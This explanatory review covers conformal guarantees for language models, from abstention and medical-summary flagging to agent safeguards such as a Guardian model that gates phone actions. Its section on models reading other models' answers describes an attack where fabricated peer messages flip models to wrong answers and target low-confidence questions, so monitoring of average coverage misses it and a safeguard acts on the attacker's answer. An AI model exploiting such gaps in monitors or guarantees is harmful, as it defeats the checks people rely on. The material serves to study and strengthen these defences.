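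The filtered solutions were error-free 90% of the time and kept close to 80% of the steps. An error-free solution may still be unfinished, and at the 90% target only 64% of the error-free solutions contained a correct final answer, the same share as with the ordinary filter.

The steps that remain after filtering can help the model try again. GPT's error rate on the problems was initially 28%. It fell to 10% when the researchers gave GPT the coherent partial solutions, filtered at a 95% target, and asked it to fill the gaps, but only to 26% with solutions from the ordinary filter. The completed solutions have no conformal guarantee, because the model adds new steps after filtering.

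### Declining to answer

A model can also withhold a whole answer. According to *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Yadkori and colleagues used conformal risk control in 2024 to limit the probability that the model both answers and is wrong. This still allows a high error rate among the answers given, since a model that answers only 20% of questions and gets half of those wrong meets a 10% limit.

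Xu and colleagues instead target the share of given answers that are right. They first calibrate a threshold on the model's uncertainty, so that it answers a new question with probability at least 1 − α and otherwise says "I don't know". Here α is the rate of refusals, not of errors. Suppose c of the n calibration answers are right, and the threshold lets through a share 1 − β of the right ones. Bayes' rule then gives

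P(right, given that the model answers) ≥ (1 − β)/(1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n.

Suppose the model answers 600 of 1,000 calibration questions correctly, it may answer half of all questions, and 70% of the right answers pass the threshold. The bound is then 84%, which matches a direct count, since 420 of the 500 answers that pass are right.

The formula uses the model's accuracy on the calibration questions, c/n, as its true accuracy. The bound is therefore closer to an estimate than to a finite-sample guarantee, which is how Xu and colleagues present it. Another 1,000 questions could easily give an accuracy one or two points higher or lower. The guarantee on how often the model answers does not have this weakness. With a new uncertainty score based on the model's internal representations, an average of 75% of the model's answers were right across six data sets.

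### Hallucinations and omissions in medical summaries

Deleting claims or withholding answers reduces false statements but also leaves information out. In a summary of a patient's records, a missing allergy can be as dangerous as an invented one. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves the summary unchanged and marks passages for a clinician to check. The system flags sentences in the summary that the records may not support, and sentences in the records that look important but seem to be missing from the summary. It calibrates the two kinds of flag separately.

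For hallucinations, the probability that a summary contains any unflagged unsupported sentence is at most α. For omissions, α limits the expected share of a document's omitted sentences that the system fails to flag. The omission guarantee holds with 95% confidence over the draw of the calibration set.

Finding omissions takes two thresholds, one for how important a sentence is and one for how likely it is to be missing. Bedi and colleagues use Learn then Test to choose both thresholds jointly. Calibrating only the first threshold and then adding the second would break the guarantee, because the second removes some flags that were present during calibration. In their tests, this shortcut left between 19% and 50% of omissions unflagged on average, when the limit was 15%.

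The table shows the main results for summaries by the open model Llama 3.3 70B, with a limit of 15% for both risks.

| Source text | Summaries with an unflagged hallucination | Summary sentences flagged | Omissions left unflagged | Source sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with patients | 12.2% | 13.7% | 5.7% | 29.3% |
| Records of hospital stays | 12.5% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 62.0% |
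| Chest X-ray findings | 5.7% | 24.4% | 2.0% | 26.4% |
| Records for discharge summaries | 12.8% | 22.6% | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Biomedical articles | 6.8% | 7.7% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Both risks stayed below the limit in every case. Checking for hallucinations takes little extra reading, but checking for omissions in a long record means rereading most of it. For discharge summaries, the system flagged an average of 236 source sentences per patient. Rejecting doubtful summaries would also have controlled the risk of hallucinations, but it would have discarded 28% to 84% of the summaries, including many without hallucinations.

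In a small trial, three clinicians carried out 75 reviews. They found 50% of the omissions without the flags. With the flags, either the clinician or the system marked 79% of the omissions, whether or not these ended up in the final summary, and the reviews took no longer. The share that the clinicians found themselves rose to 60%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

The guarantees also depend on who labels the errors. GPT-5 labelled the calibration data, and a smaller model from the same family scored the sentences, so the two may overlook the same mistakes. When the researchers simulated such shared mistakes in the labels, the proportion of discharge summaries with an unflagged hallucination rose to 27%. Two clinicians also labelled 46 documents, and the system had flagged 88% of the sentences they considered hallucinated. For omissions in the conversations with patients,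 the system had missed 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, which is above the 15% limit.

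## Do the guarantees for language models hold up in use?

A developer calibrates a claim filter on labelled answers. If the developer later switches to another language model, lets the model read other models' messages or gives it tools, the calibration data may no longer resemble the model's output. Several papers from 2026 measured how well the guarantee holds after such changes.

### Answers written from documents

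In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model receives a document such as a Wikipedia page and answers from it. This reduces errors but guarantees nothing. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, tested whether conformal factuality, which deletes claims that score below a calibrated threshold, can add a guarantee. They used three collections of questions:

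- FActScore asks for short biographies of 601 people, and the document is the person's Wikipedia page.
- A sample of 1,050 competition problems comes from MATH, and the document is a summary of the necessary mathematics, written by OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano.
- A sample of 1,000 search queries comes from Natural Questions, and the document is a passage that contains the answer.

The tests assumed perfect retrieval, so every document contained enough information to answer the question. A real search tool will sometimes return the wrong page.

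The open models tested came from the Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss families and had between 135 million and 117 billion parameters. Gpt-5-nano split the answers into claims and labelled each claim true or false. In many tests it also wrote the answers.

One kind of scorer asked a language model how confident it was in a claim. The other was an entailment model, a small network trained to judge whether one text follows from another. For the language models, numerical scores worked better than yes-or-no verdicts, and averaging five replies helped. Scoring improved with model size for Llama, got worse for Qwen3, and showed no pattern for SmolLM2.

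An entailment model with 184 million parameters did at least as well as the language models on the biographies, but scoring with the language models kept more true claims on the mathematics problems. An earlier comparison, *On the Scoring Functions for RAG-based Conformal Factuality* (2025), found that language models that see the document did better, though entailment let through the fewest false claims when the researchers planted some. Chen and colleagues report that gpt-oss-20b uses more than 100 times as much computation as entailment. Their own estimates give a factor of about 29 for a single reply, so the larger figure holds only if the language model scores each claim several times.

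### Empty answers

At high factuality targets, every scorer deleted most of the true claims, and many answers ended up empty. An empty answer counts as factual because it contains no false claims. The method depends on this convention because it falls back on deleting every claim when a scorer cannot separate true claims from false ones.

An empty answer contains no false claims, so counting empty answers makes the rest look more accurate than they are. Suppose 90 of 100 answers contain no false claims, but 40 of the 100 are empty. Then 50 of the 60 remaining answers, or 83%, contain no false claims. If 60 are empty, the share drops to 75%. Chen and colleagues propose reporting both the share of answers that are not empty and the factuality of those answers alone.

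They also measure whether the remaining text is sufficient to answer the question, since filtering can leave text that is correct but omits the fact the user asked for. A good document can supply missing facts, which filtering can't do. For little-known people, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters gave sufficient answers about as often as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro once it had the Wikipedia page.

### Calibration on another model's claims

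In their first stress test, Chen and colleagues filtered the output of small open models with thresholds calculated from either 50 answers by the same model or the GPT-4 answers that Mohri and Hashimoto had checked by hand. With thresholds from the GPT-4 answers, factuality could fall below the target, especially at high targets, and the shortfall was largest on the mathematics problems.

Some entailment scorers seemed to withstand the change when Qwen3 wrote the answers, but they did so by deleting many more true claims. The same scorers behaved differently when Llama or SmolLM2 wrote the answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that developers must collect calibration data with the same generator and scorer they will deploy.

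However, this test changed the labelling standard as well as the generator. Mohri and Hashimoto had counted subjective claims as true, whereas gpt-5-nano had instructions to mark ambiguous or unsupported claims as false. A stricter labeller finds more errors in the same text, so part of the shortfall may come from the labels. The practical lesson is similar, because a developer who uses someone else's calibration data also adopts their standard for what counts as true.

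### Plausible false claims

The second stress test replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer with false ones and left the calibration answers unchanged. GPT-5-nano wrote the false claims by altering true ones, for example by naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. It then checked whether a language model might plausibly make each mistake, and tried again if not.

Factuality dropped sharply as the share of false claims rose, on all three collections and with all three models tested. On the mathematics problems, it fell quickly even when the share was 10%. One reason is that a single surviving false claim makes the whole answer count as wrong.

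Chen and colleagues then also planted false claims in the calibration answers. When they planted the same share as in the test answers, 25%, factuality returned to the target. When they planted only 10%, factuality stayed well below the target.

This also empties answers, because an answer's safe threshold is the score of its highest-scoring false claim. In the earlier biography of a composer, a planted claim with a score of 0.95 would raise the safe threshold from 0.62 to 0.95. Many such answers in the calibration set raise the threshold applied to all new answers, which then lose every claim, true or false, that scores no higher than the threshold.

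Suppose, as an extreme case, that the scores are random and each answer has ten claims, one of them false. To meet a 90% target, the filter can keep each claim only 10% of the time, which leaves 35% of answers empty. If three of the ten claims are false, it can keep each claim only 3.5% of the time, and 70% of answers are empty. A good scorer would leave far fewer answers empty, but the planted claims were chosen to be hard to spot.

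Replacing a quarter of all true claims is a more severe change than most model updates would cause. The test more closely resembles a deliberate attack or a system whose documents contain misinformation.

One proposed remedy is *CoFact* (2026), which continually estimates how incoming data differ from the calibration data and reweights the calibration cases to match. It comes with a bound on how far the actual hallucination rate can stray from its target. It is designed for covariate shift, so it would help if users began asking about more obscure people. But planted claims change the answers to the same questions, and reweighting the calibration cases does not correct for that.

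### Who decides what is true

The proof of conformal factuality uses only the labels in the calibration set. If a language model supplies those labels, the guarantee applies to what that model would judge factual, which may differ from what is true.

Suppose the labeller passes 5% of false claims and never rejects a true one. With a 90% target, the filtered text has at least a 90% chance of containing no claim that this labeller would reject. If the labeller's oversights are random, it would reject a claim in at least 95% of the texts that contain a false one. At most 10%/0.95 of texts can then contain a false claim, so the oversights only raise the limit from 10% to about 10.5%.

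The loss is much larger if the labeller and the scorer make the same mistakes. Suppose each answer has four false claims before filtering, the labeller passes 5% of false claims, and those claims also score high enough to survive the filter. Then 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% of answers keep at least one of them. If these errors are independent of the others, only 0.9 × 0.815 = 73% of filtered answers are free of false claims. A developer who tests the filter with the same labeller would still measure 90%.

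A labeller and a scorer are likely to make the same mistakes when they are related models or learned from similar data. In Bedi and colleagues' simulation with medical summaries, shared mistakes pushed the risk well above its limit. People auditing a labeller should therefore concentrate on the claims that survive the filter, where its mistakes do the most damage.

Chen and colleagues compared their labeller, GPT-5-nano, with two graduate students, who each labelled 200 claims from the biographies. The model agreed with the students on 76.5% and 77.0% of the claims, and the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. Chen and colleagues take this as support for using the model, since it agreed with the students at least as often as they agreed with each other.

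The result is less reassuring for the guarantee because the students often disagreed about what was true. If disagreements were independent across claims, two people with 73% agreement would give the same verdict on every claim in a ten-claim answer only 4% of the time. Agreement rates are also hard to interpret without knowing how many claims were true. Two people who each called 80% of claims true at random would agree on 68% of them by chance.

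For the biographies, the labeller was instructed to pass claims that the Wikipedia page supports. Even a perfect labeller could therefore pass a false claim if the page is wrong or out of date, and would fail a true claim that the page omits.

### Models that see other models' answers

Some systems let several language models discuss a question before they answer. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) showed that such discussion can invalidate a prediction set even when the question stays the same.

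One study calibrated four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. At test time, the model also saw six short messages from invented speakers who all chose the same wrong option. With a 90% target and one threshold for all models, coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9%. When the messages were split or all named the right option, coverage rose to about 94%. With a 95% target, the wrong messages reduced coverage to 86.4%. With a 99% target, coverage did not drop, but the prediction sets contained nearly every option.

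The table shows results with a separate threshold for each model.

| Model | Average probability of the right answer, alone | Average drop after the wrong messages | Coverage after the wrong messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.75 | 0.15 | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 0.23 | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.38 | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.75 | 61% |

Gemma and Qwen were about equally confident when they answered alone, so confidence did not predict which model would change its answer under pressure. Hu and Su recommend measuring how often a model changes a correct answer under pressure. Across six models, this rate predicted fairly well how they ranked on coverage under pressure, but six models are too few to set a safe limit.

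Coverage also fell much more on some questions than on average. Hu and Su combined the four models by averaging their probabilities. Coverage of this combined predictor fell from 90.1% to 75.7% overall, but from 87.3% to 47.4% on the tenth of the questions where the right answer had only just made it into the set. That group has only about 30 of the roughly 300 questions in the combined test, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a drop of 40 points is too large to be chance.

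An attacker can find vulnerable questions without knowing the right answers. Attacking the 10% of questions on which the system reported the least confidence reduced coverage on those questions from 92.2% to 51.9%. Overall coverage fell only to 86.0%, so someone who monitors the average might not notice.

Wrong sets can also trigger wrong actions. Hu and Su rebuilt a safeguard that Wang, Xie and colleagues had proposed for debates between models. The system acts alone when the prediction set has one answer and otherwise asks a person. Of the questions where the messages turned the combined predictor's top answer from right to wrong, 12% (about 8 of 64 in a typical test) produced a set with only the attacker's answer, so the system acted on it. The share was 71% for Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, the largest model they tested.

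### Why reweighting cannot repair the sets

The messages break the assumption that the scores are exchangeable. The questions in the calibration and test sets are alike, but the messages change how the model scores the right answer. Covariate-shift weights compare how common each question is in the two sets, so here every weight is 1 and the correction does nothing. A developer could treat the messages as part of the input, but the weights would then depend on how likely each set of messages is, which an attacker can change at will.

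Calibrating on answers given under pressure restored coverage to 90.0%, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, and the system acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% before the attack. Hu and Su regard this repair as impractical because the developer would have to know which questions an attacker will choose. They suggest testing calibration on a mixture of invented conversations, or on the worst of them. Csillag and colleagues' method for strategic responses takes the second approach and would protect against any conversation on the developer's list.

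A simple way to keep the original guarantee is to build the prediction set from the answer the model gives before it sees any messages. Participants in the discussion then can't corrupt the set, but they can't improve it either.

The messages were fabricated, and Hu and Su did not attack a working multi-agent system. The models date from 2024, so current models may give in more or less often.

### Agents that take many steps

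An agent acts, observes the result and acts again, and one task may take dozens of steps. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A trained model, the Guardian, scores the risk of each proposed action. The phone executes the action if the score is below a calibrated threshold. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to ask the user, reconsider or stop. If the steps are exchangeable, the threshold ensures that

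P(the next action is harmful and the Guardian lets it through) ≤ α.

Feng and colleagues write that with α = 1%, at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. But the formula bounds harmful actions as a share of all proposed actions. If the agent executes only half of its proposals, up to 2% of the executed actions can be harmful.

The risk also accumulates over a task. With a 1% risk at each of 20 steps, the chance of at least one harmful action is 18% if the steps are independent, and it can be as high as 20%. To guarantee a risk of at most 1% for the whole task by limiting the risk at each step, the user would need a limit of 0.05% per step, which requires at least 1,999 calibration steps.

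Steps within a run are not independent, however, so even the guarantee for single steps may not hold. If an agent opens the wrong conversation, every message it types there goes to the wrong person. Suppose a developer has 50 runs of 20 steps, and all steps in a run have the same score. To set an ordinary conformal threshold with α = 1%, the developer treats the steps as 1,000 separate cases and takes the 991st smallest score, which belongs to the run with the highest score. The score of a new run exceeds this threshold with a probability of 1/51, or about 2%, twice the intended error rate. The 1,000 steps provide only 50 separate scores, and α = 1% requires at least 99.

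Feng and colleagues partly address this problem. They assign whole runs to training, calibration or testing, and keep runs from the same task template together, so near copies of a test step can't appear in the calibration set. But their formula still counts steps rather than runs. They also describe how to reweight the calibration data when people use different apps, but don't claim that this restores the original guarantee.

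The results vary with which actions are counted. In one experiment with a 5% limit and 1,075 held-out steps, the system reportedly executed harmful actions in 26 steps (2.42%). In another with the same threshold, the reported figure is 61 steps (5.67%), which exceeds the limit. The second experiment's total of executed actions is also higher by 36, probably because it includes actions that the Guardian rejected and the Diagnostician then allowed. If so, 35 of those 36 actions were harmful. The conformal threshold controls only what the Guardian lets through, so the guarantee doesn't cover later decisions to proceed.

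Feng and colleagues also ran the system on 150 tasks designed to provoke harm. It executed harmful actions in 4.37% of steps, compared with 3.58% for the agent without the safeguard. But the safeguarded agent executed many more actions, and a slightly smaller share of them was harmful (5.3% compared with 6.4%). Another language model judged which steps were harmful, so these figures also depend on a labeller.

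### Whole runs as calibration cases

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, calibrate on whole runs. They give each step a risk score between 0 and 1 and combine the scores into

risk of the run = 1 − (1 − S₁) × (1 − S₂) × … × (1 − S_T).

Three steps with scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.02 give a run a score of 0.16. The system accepts a run if its score is below a threshold, and otherwise stops, searches again or asks a person. Conformal risk control sets the threshold so that the probability of accepting a failed run is at most α. The steps can depend on each other in any way, because the proof requires only that complete runs are exchangeable.

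Here, a run also counts as failed if the agent found the wrong document or a tool gave a wrong result, even if the final answer looks fine. Calibrating on the final answer alone misses these failures. But a user who cares only about the answer may not count a run as failed if it reaches the right answer by luck, so the definition of failure should depend on the use.

Opoku and Banahene tested the method with an automated agent that searched Wikipedia passages and sometimes used a counting tool. The test involved no commercial language model. Halfway through, they made the tasks harder and retrieval less reliable. After this change, the share of runs that the system accepted even though they had failed was 35.5% with calibration on final answers and 5.5% with the full method, compared with a target of 8%.

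The full method achieved this by stopping 86.4% of the runs and accepting only 13.6%. Failed runs that it accepted made up 5.5% of the total, so about 40% of the accepted runs had failed. A simpler version, which also calibrated on whole runs but did not adjust for the change, had a risk of 22.9%. Calibrating on whole runs deals with dependence between steps, but new runs still have to resemble the old ones.

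### Tools that change

When a search index or another tool changes, the full method gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones. The guarantee then becomes

risk ≤ α + L × W.

W is a distance between the current runs and the reweighted calibration runs, and L is an upper limit on how fast the risk can change with that distance, but neither value is known.

The bound also requires a safety margin, because reweighting leaves fewer effective cases. The risk on the calibration runs must be below α by

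√(ln(m/δ) / (2 × effective sample size)),

where m is the number of thresholds considered and δ the accepted chance of an unlucky calibration set. In the test with the Wikipedia passages, the effective sample size was about 321. With ten thresholds and δ = 5%, the margin is 9.1 percentage points, more than the entire 8% target. No threshold can satisfy that condition, so the theorem gives no guarantee in this case.

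In a separate simulation, Opoku and Banahene estimated that the drift term and the margin together added 67.5 percentage points to the target, which would allow a risk of about 75%. The actual risk was 0.3%, but the system had stopped 97.7% of the runs. They present the estimate as a warning signal and advise developers to stop more runs or collect new calibration data when the estimate is high.

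The estimate of W can also be too low, because it compares the average features of old and new runs, and these averages can match even when the runs differ greatly. Opoku and Banahene acknowledge that the features may miss a new kind of failure. Conformal Policy Control does not solve this, since it corrects only for changes in the agent's own choices. If a search tool starts returning outdated pages that look like the old ones, the estimated drift stays near zero, and the developer will find the problem only by checking recent runs.
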